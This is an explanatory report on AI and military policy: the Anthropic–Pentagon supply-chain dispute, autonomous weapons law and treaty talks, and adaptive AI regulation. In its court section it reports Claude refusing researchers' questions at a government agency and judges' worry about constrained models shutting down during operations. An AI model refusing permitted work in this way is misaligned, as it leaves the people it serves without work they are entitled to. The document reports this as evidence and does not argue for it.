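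Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Under Directive 3000.09, Michael's office is one of the three that approve autonomous weapons before development.

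The accountability argument is strong when a company wants to approve individual operations, but much weaker when the company sets a fixed limit that both sides know in advance, because the military can plan around the limit or buy another product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to one of them.

"All lawful uses" is also a vaguer limit than it sounds, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and the main American restriction on them is a policy that the department wrote for itself. A model's developer may also know more than the customer about whether the model is reliable enough to select targets, since that is partly a technical question. The government can answer that it tests models before using them and that Congress, not a company, should fill any gaps in the law, though Congress has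 not yet done so.

### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. The law behind one of the designations defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. Once the military had installed a model, the company could not access, alter or shut it down. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but noted that the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

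A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that the law applies even without bad intent. In its view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company never changed the model again.

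Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would breach its terms. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic later fixed the problem. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

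The majority also found that the designation was a response to failed contract negotiations and had nothing to do with Anthropic's public statements. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the reasoning could extend to other suppliers, such as a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

Lin's order still blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely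 because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's two limits, because it could buy from a supplier that has none.

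## Autonomous weapons under the law of war and the attempt to agree a treaty

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs every weapon, whatever its technology. Defence ministries and armies can rewrite their own principles or replace suppliers whose conditions they dislike, but they cannot repeal this law. Nearly all governments accept that it governs autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Diplomats have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write rules, which may or may not be binding.

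### Four duties and a weapon that picks its own targets

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States, Israel, Turkey and India have not, but some of its rules, including those on distinction and proportionality, also bind them as customary law.

The law of war places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, not on the weapon. The legal question is therefore whether a commander who uses an autonomous weapon can still fulfil her duties. Suppose an officer launches a drone at six in the morning to search a district for four hours and attack any armoured vehicles it finds.

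Distinction means that an attacker may target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, and software can learn to recognise its shape, but a farmhouse qualifies only while someone is using it to fight, which its shape doesn't reveal. People are even harder to classify, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding his sheep. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must assume that he is. A drone that targeted people would therefore need to estimate its own uncertainty reliably and hold fire when that uncertainty was high.

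Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might estimate how many people are standing near a tank, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plans. A tank at a crossroads matters far more an hour before an advance than a week after it. An officer who launches an autonomous drone at six o'clock also has to judge then every attack it might make before ten. If a tank parks beside a school at nine, her judgement may no longer hold. She could program a limit, such as no attack with more than three people nearby, but the same limit would apply to a tank on an empty road and to one about to shell a town.

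The duty to take precautions requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify targets, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees a child can turn away, but the officer can call off a drone's attack only if she is watching and still has a radio link. Armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam those links. Without a link, either the drone has to detect reasons to stop, or the officer has to choose an area and a period so limited that little can change.

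Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must review, before any fighting starts, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded governments in March that this is already a legal obligation. Testers can measure how far artillery shells land from the aiming point. A drone's reliability also depends on snow, dust, camouflage and what else is in the area, and a software update can change that reliability overnight. Reviewers then have to decide which updates amount to a new weapon. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, shows that the United States and France considered this question unsettled.

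None of these duties makes every autonomous weapon unlawful. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea attacks objects that are military by nature, in a place with few civilians, for a few minutes at a time. Complying with the duties becomes harder when a weapon operates for longer, among more civilians, or against people.

### How 95% accuracy becomes 28%

Suppose the drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. Its classifier, the software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, correctly sorts 95% of each. It flags 19 of the 20 targets, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 objects, which is 49. If the drone attacked all 68 objects it flagged, 49 of its attacks, or about 72%, would be on the wrong object.

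The result is poor because targets are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same classifier would flag 475 of them and 25 other objects, so 95% of its flags would be correct. A manufacturer that tested the drone on equal numbers of tanks and lorries could truthfully advertise 95%, but the army would learn very little about how the drone would perform in a district where one object in fifty is a target. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, since a drone that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the objects. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it still found 19 targets, the drone could wrongly flag only two of the 980 other objects, which means being right about 99.8% of non-targets.

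The 95% figure is invented, and designers can improve on the result. They can set the drone to flag only objects it classifies with high confidence, though it will then miss more targets. They can also have it check each object twice. If the second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first, about 18 targets and two or three other objects would pass both, and 88% of the final flags would be correct. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. A tractor towing a long pipe that looks like a rocket launcher from the north may well look like one from the west, and an enemy will build decoys to fool both checks.

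The calculation also gives all 49 errors the same weight, whether the object is a boulder or an ambulance. It counts a tank beside a school as a correct flag, although attacking it might be disproportionate. It doesn't show how many mistakes a pilot would have made over the same district. The law of war sets no minimum percentage, nor does it offer a starting point like the four-fifths ratio American employers had. An officer who knew that 28% of the flags were correct could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify her targets, but there is no agreement on whether 88% would be enough.

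### Who answers for a wrongful attack

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled their surrender. The aircraft is working properly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this could stand trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

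Sparrow argues that the programmers of an autonomous weapon are to blame for a massacre it commits if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets, the army accepted that risk, and if the weapon learns from experience, they couldn't have predicted what it would do. The commander didn't order the massacre when she ordered the mission, and it is less fair to blame her the more the weapon makes its own choices. Punishing the weapon makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can be, so using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares it to sending children into battle, because they too act for themselves without being fully responsible for what they do.

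The argument works best for a machine with something like its own reasons. The drone in the example is far from that, since it compares images with patterns. If the officer sends it over a crowded town in weather it hasn't been tested in, she is reckless, and a court can reach that conclusion without a new theory.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also question whether a death without a culprit is always a moral problem. Engineers build bridges to an accepted level of risk. If a bridge that meets the standard collapses in a freak storm, people may die without anyone being at fault. Governments could similarly set a tolerable failure rate for weapons and hold makers and users responsible for keeping to it. This is a good reply in principle, but no government has published such a rate, and the people at risk from a weapon, unlike those who cross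 a bridge, usually have no say in the risk they face.

A narrower legal gap remains even for simple systems. War crimes generally require intent, or at least recklessness. If a properly tested drone kills a family because of an error nobody foresaw, the officer who used it has probably committed no crime, just as a pilot hasn't if he acts on an intelligence analyst's honest mistake. The officer's state may owe compensation, but the survivors usually have no court where they can claim it. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common because they divide one decision among programmers, testers, reviewers and officers, each of whom did a small part of it reasonably well.

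### Whether machines could obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, starts from how soldiers behave. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) cites an army survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property without need. Arkin argues that a robot would feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and that it could wait until it was sure because it wouldn't have to shoot first to save itself. He adds that it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow and record crimes by the soldiers around it, who might then commit fewer.

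His design includes an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions, such as firing on a hospital. It also requires a positive reason in the robot's orders to use force, so an attack isn't permitted merely because no rule forbids it. Then it estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or an angle that keeps the harm within limits. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

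Arkin doesn't claim that existing robots can do all this. He thinks robots should have to do better than soldiers, which is far short of perfection, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet that standard.

The governor depends on the classifier to tell it what the robot is looking at. It can forbid an attack on an ambulance only if the classifier has recognised the ambulance, and it would approve many of the 49 wrong flags because the classifier has labelled them "target". Arkin's comparison of the robot with a frightened soldier also leaves out a third option, an officer far from the fighting who has the same sensors and a governor that can veto her shots but can't start an attack. This arrangement would bring most of the same benefits, and full autonomy would add to them mainly when the radio link fails or a decision has to be made within seconds. Soldiers also sometimes refuse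 to take part in atrocities, whereas a government planning to commit one with robots could remove the governor.

### The dignity objection

Other critics would object even to a robot that met Arkin's standard. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, both argued in the early 2010s that a person must make the decision to kill another person. A person can recognise that a human life is at stake and ask whether there is sufficient reason to end it, whereas software that compares a body's heat and movement with a profile can do neither. On this view, leaving the decision to software wrongs even an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed, because no person has considered whether he should die.

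In 2023, Egypt's representative told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that an algorithm must never be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

A sceptic can answer that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone either, and that gunners rarely see the people they kill. Defenders of the dignity objection reply that a person chose the shell's target and when to fire. That difference is real, but small when the gunner knows only a map reference. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60, respect for dignity would also require accepting 40 more deaths, and the families of those 40 might not see that as respect. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey (2019) opposes such weapons but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. The argument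 is strongest against weapons that target people and has almost no force against a gun that shoots down missiles.

### Banning some systems and restricting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to treat those two weapons differently, banning some systems and limiting the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, has the most detailed proposal. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest.

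The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people mainly by the risk of unlawful killing. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Police forces might also adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire them too. The ban would cover any system that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or that has a target profile representing people.

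The other weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its normal route. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but a weapon programmed during that time might strike it after they have left. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and in which situations, so that a person can supervise it and intervene.

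Under these rules the officer could probably still use her drone against armoured vehicles, for less than four hours and away from houses, but she could never use one to find infantry. The rules distinguish attacks by what triggers them, not by who dies, since a strike on a tank kills the crew. This distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce errors than as a way to protect dignity, because a tank is much easier to identify than a combatant and can't become protected by surrendering, as a combatant can.

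In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and proposed such control as a requirement for every attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, so it should stop when a good commander would want it to stop. At least one person who designed or used the system must also understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

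In practice the officer would have to know what the drone reacts to and when it fails. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls this "functional understanding". She would also need current information about the district, and would have to limit the mission to the time and area for which that information was reliable. If conditions could change during the mission, she would need a working link to the drone and enough time to use it.

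Approving each attack satisfies few of these conditions by itself. If the drone sends the operator its 68 flags over an hour, she has 53 seconds for each. Suppose she rejects nine in ten of the wrong flags and none of the right ones. The drone then makes about 24 attacks, of which 19, or roughly 80%, are on lawful targets, compared with 28% of the original flags. This assumes that she stays alert and has some evidence besides the picture that misled the drone. An operator who merely confirms what the screen shows adds little, as the accounts of Lavender suggest. But the crew of a ship's gun may have meaningful control without approving any shot, because they know what is coming, where it is coming from and when to turn the gun off.

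### The text that the experts agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines and incendiary bombs. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers meant to blind people, before such lasers had become common in any army. On autonomous weapons, they have mostly agreed only to keep talking. At the previous review conference, in 2021, countries also declined to start negotiating a treaty, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported.

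In 2023 the members told a group of governmental experts to write the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the September meeting that the contents include a definition, a statement that the law of war applies with some related prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, risk-reduction measures covering development through use, and provisions on responsibility.

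The definition was a considerable achievement, because governments had argued about it for a decade. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same experts, described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In another United Nations transcript, the chair said he understood the final wording to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so a maker can't avoid the definition by advertising a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft. On his reading, a weapon sent to attack a particular enemy formation that officers have already picked out falls outside the definition, but a weapon told to look for tanks falls inside it, because the weapon itself determines which objects to attack.

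The prohibitions are weaker than the ICRC wanted. The July draft already lacked both a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Austria complained that a few delegations had then deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which the ICRC had specifically asked governments to keep.

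Some governments also accepted the text but disagreed about what it obliges them to do. Before the text was adopted, Turkey put on record that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has, and that references to control don't require constant human supervision. It added that the work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey therefore sees only a technical description of existing law in a clause that Austria considers the start of a treaty.

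### Why governments disagree

Russia gave its reasons at the September meeting. It believes existing law fully applies, sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. It agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States argued that the experts needed several more years, working in specialised subgroups, to determine how existing rules apply. It also proposed that states share their practice voluntarily. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the American broadcaster NPR, Washington wanted non-binding guidelines and a five-year process. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that the United States voted against a related resolution on military AI in 2025, arguing that it could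 lead to global control over a critical technology and over American forces. In a 2018 paper for the experts, the United States had argued, much like Arkin, that autonomy could make attacks more accurate.

Israel also opposed binding rules in November. In earlier sessions it maintained that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that these weapons could be more precise than the alternatives. All three countries have an interest in the outcome because they are developing military AI and a treaty would limit what they can do with it, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

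Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules leave too much for each army to decide. Austria fears that countries will interpret the rules in many different ways. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists dangers including indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and the loss of accountability. It urges governments to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

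Both sides have a point about timing. A ban written too early could rule out a weapon that would have spared civilians. But once armies have bought thousands of drones and trained around them, they will resist any rule that makes the drones useless. The ICRC's proposal reduces the risk of banning too much, because it would leave most uses against tanks, ships and missiles lawful. The claim that existing law is enough is hard to reconcile with the American request for years of further work on how to apply it.

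Verification is a harder problem for a treaty's supporters. An inspector can count missiles, but the same drone may be remotely controlled or autonomous depending on its software. This may be one reason reports about current use conflict. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls the weapons "already a reality", while experts cited by IBTimes UK saw no evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous lethal one. After a strike, outsiders often can't tell whether a person approved it. Inspectors would need access to code and training data, and Turkey has already ruled out any duty to share either. A treaty without inspections could still work the way the ban on blinding lasers does, by relying on each army's own orders and the embarrassment of a breach.

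### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour. Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and fewer governments will insist on a treaty than voted for the resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had passed the year before by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and had not brought a treaty much closer. A better measure is the count by Stop Killer Robots (2026), which found that by August 66 of the convention's 128 members, just over half, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

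The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, such as campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other country supported the demand. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries favoured such rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan outlet that drew on Reuters.

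The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, according to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster. It will then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on "develop" instead, while the Associated Press story in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* gives the word as "elaborate".

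The change of verb matters less than the instrument's legal form, which is still undecided. The earlier mandate covered only elements of an instrument, so a mandate to write the whole instrument is some progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and objected that campaigners had been shut out of many of the discussions.

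Supporters could negotiate outside the convention. The General Assembly decides by vote, so three governments couldn't stop it from starting talks. Campaigners and friendly governments took a similar route in 1997 to agree a ban on anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave.

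If the main military powers don't join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still influence manufacturers, allies and public opinion, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. South Korea, India and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between different forums. South Africa still wants a negotiating mandate, and it will need the consent of the United States and Russia to get one inside the convention in 2028.

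## The case for adaptive regulation and the objections to it

The dispute over when to restrict autonomous weapons is one case of a dilemma that David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, so many people rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

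Adaptive regulation is meant to avoid this choice. It consists of binding rules with a built-in procedure for revising them as evidence or technology changes, so lawmakers can act early on what they know and correct their mistakes later.

### From slow laws to revisable rules

In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote about a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", which is that technology usually develops faster than the law. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, use the EU's AI Act as an example. The version the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses. Models like the one behind ChatGPT didn't fit, because they have no particular use until someone builds a product on them. Legislators could add rules for these models only because they were still negotiating the Act. Reuel and Undheim argue that the Act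 might have been largely ineffective against such models if they had become popular after it passed.

Supporters of adaptive regulation usually argue that the principles in ethics frameworks are too vague to oblige anyone to do anything and that statutes are too slow to keep up, so binding rules must be revisable. That conclusion is too broad. Title VII dates from 1964 and covered hiring software without amendment, because it forbids discrimination whatever tool the employer uses. Most rules that go out of date name a technique, a number or a list of products. Lawmakers need a quick way to revise those parts of a law, but they have much less reason to make its basic duties easy to change.

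Revising a rule also can't reverse what people did under the old one. If a developer publishes a model's weights and regulators learn a year later that the model helps people make pathogens, a stricter rule won't remove the copies people already have. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Regulators who use adaptive rules for AI therefore still have to be cautious about irreversible steps at the start, when they know least.

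### The parts of an adaptive rule

An adaptive rule needs someone to watch for changes, a condition that makes a revision due, someone with authority to revise the rule, a procedure for doing so, and a date on which some provision lapses if nobody acts. The EU's threshold for the most capable models, 10^25 training operations, has the first four in some form but no lapse date.

| Part | Question | The EU's compute threshold |
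|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Who watches for changes? | The Commission, with a scientific panel that can alert it to particular models |
| Trigger | When is a revision due? | "When necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art |
| Authority | Who can change the rule? | The Commission, without a new law |
| Procedure | Who can stop the change? | The European Parliament or the Council, within three months, or six if either extends the period |
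| Expiry | What lapses if nobody acts? | Nothing: the Commission's power renews itself every five years, and the threshold has no end date |

Article 51(3), in the European Commission's online text, provides for amendments by delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes under powers granted by the EU's legislature. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, the purpose is to ensure that the framework "can be adapted where necessary". Under the terms in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, the powers last for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renew automatically, unless Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, opposes this. *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation* covers the extra three months for objections.

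Article 51(3) provides for updating the threshold, although Reuel and Undheim criticise the threshold for having no such provision. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls the provision a statutory duty. Its main weakness is that its trigger, "when necessary", specifies no date or measurement. In July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25.

Suppose better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10^24. A developer could then reach it while staying far below a threshold fixed at 10^25.

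Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute that language models need. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, the performance of a model trained with 10^25 operations could be matched two years later with between 3.6 × 10^23 and 3.0 × 10^24 operations. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that small models had gained much less than large ones, so there may be no single rate.

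A formula that lowered the threshold automatically would have the same uncertainty. Even with an accurate rate, it wouldn't work for long. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^23 operations in just over four years, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

The Commission could have reason to raise the compute threshold or to lower it. The Act uses the threshold to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If leading developers come to use ten times as much compute as before, a model trained with 10^25 operations may no longer be among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Someone worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, would want to lower it, because training a model with that capability takes less compute every year. The Commission's power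 to amend the threshold doesn't settle which aim should come first. In the meantime, the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, but it has to identify them first.

### When to replace principles with rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance whether they are complying with a limit, and the police can check with a camera. But a limit of 70 miles an hour is too high in fog and may be too low on an empty road in good weather. The instruction covers both cases, though drivers and police may disagree about what is reasonable. Setting a limit also requires knowing roughly what speed is safe, and Schuett and colleagues think regulators mostly lack the equivalent knowledge about frontier models.

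They therefore recommend starting with binding principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside parties would closely monitor developers' compliance, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. As good practice emerged, regulators would replace more of the principles with rules. They can already specify what information developers must report about their models, but requirements for safeguards against misuse should stay general because the best techniques keep changing. For example, a standard could require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaking without specifying how to achieve it.

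Unlike the 2019 principles, these would be backed by law, and someone would check compliance. Schuett and colleagues suggest placing some inspectors permanently in developers' offices. Developers might also have to submit a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough to release.

The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions, and *From Principles to Rules* accepts that people who reject them might prefer more rules. One is that developers' interests differ from the public's. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, partly because of competition, tends to support this. Another, more doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. An official judging whether a safety case is convincing needs much of the same knowledge as one writing the rule, and the EU's model-evaluation unit has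 only 36 people.

### Reviews, standards and sandboxes

The simplest way to keep a law current is a review clause. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must consider every year whether to amend the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also evaluate the Act more broadly by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Four years is about as long as the time since ChatGPT's release, and a review clause doesn't guarantee that anyone will change the rule.

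Legislators can instead leave the details to codes and technical standards, which experts can update without a new statute. The EU's code of practice works this way, and China has gone further in setting numerical requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Regulators could change these figures quickly, and anyone with the questions can check the result. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the quality and cost of the models is still unknown.

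Hadfield and Clark object to leaving such work to industry standards bodies, because many of the choices aren't technical. For example, the International Organization for Standardization has published a report with statistical measures of bias. An engineer can calculate any of them, but as the COMPAS dispute showed, someone has to decide which one counts as fair. Hadfield and Clark think that decision belongs to institutions that answer to the public.

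In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. For example, a software firm could test a new hiring screen with three employers for six months while the regulator monitors the pass rates. Reuel and Undheim recommend using sandboxes to test new rules as well as new products. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes, but Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement* reports that the deadline has moved to August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes an EU-wide sandbox that would follow in 2028.

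Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016. Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms which entered it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than firms that had not. Investors evidently valued the sandbox, but this doesn't show that it made customers safer. Sandboxes suit products whose faults appear quickly and among few users. A six-month trial with three employers would reveal little about a general chatbot that millions of people will use for other things.

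### Private regulators and California's SB 813

Hadfield and Clark propose giving the technical work of regulation to companies that a government licenses and audits. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which stresses that the government, not the regulated company, decides what regulation must achieve. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

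In hiring, the government would set the required outcome, perhaps that a screening tool may not put women at an unjustified disadvantage. Private regulators would develop their own ways of ensuring this. One might audit the training data, and another might test the tool's decisions. To get a licence, each would have to show the government that its method worked. Employers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The government would keep checking the results and could suspend or revoke licences. If better methods appeared, private regulators would have a commercial reason to adopt them without waiting for a new law. Several countries could also license the same regulator, so a company would not need a different one in each.

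The proposal is harder to apply to frontier models, although Hadfield and Clark use them as an example. In their scheme, testing companies would check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a group of experts would decide whether the tests justified "high confidence" that it doesn't. The experts would have to interpret a vague principle, much as companies do now, though they would be independent of the developer.

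Another problem, which Hadfield and Clark concede, is that competition between private regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. With five developers and three regulators, losing one customer could cost a regulator half its income or more, so it would have a strong reason to be lenient.

California adopted part of this idea when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must regularly revise those criteria as technology and good practice change, and develop procedures for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work.

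But developers don't have to hire these organisations, and the state sets requirements for the auditors rather than outcomes for the AI. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a new commission and let the organisations certify AI models. The sponsor's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the final version a "voluntary flexible framework".

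Companies may still have a reason to use it, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. California therefore has a scheme for recognising auditors but, unlike Hadfield and Clark's model, doesn't guarantee them customers.

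### Objections to rules that change

Large companies can send lobbyists to every revision of the rules, while campaign groups and small firms may manage only one or two. This makes regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they regulate, more likely. The risk is greater when the regulated company also pays the regulator. Hadfield and Clark give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate securities, the law protected them from liability for mistakes, and the government did not formally oversee them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

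Fixed rules are also open to capture, because companies lobby while legislators write a statute, and a bad statute may stay in force for decades. To guard against capture, Hadfield and Clark rely on audits, revocable licences and competitors who report each other's cheating. SB 813 allows auditors to charge market rates but bans fees that depend on the result. A developer can still choose the auditor reputed to be the most lenient. A public body that assigned auditors to companies would address this more directly.

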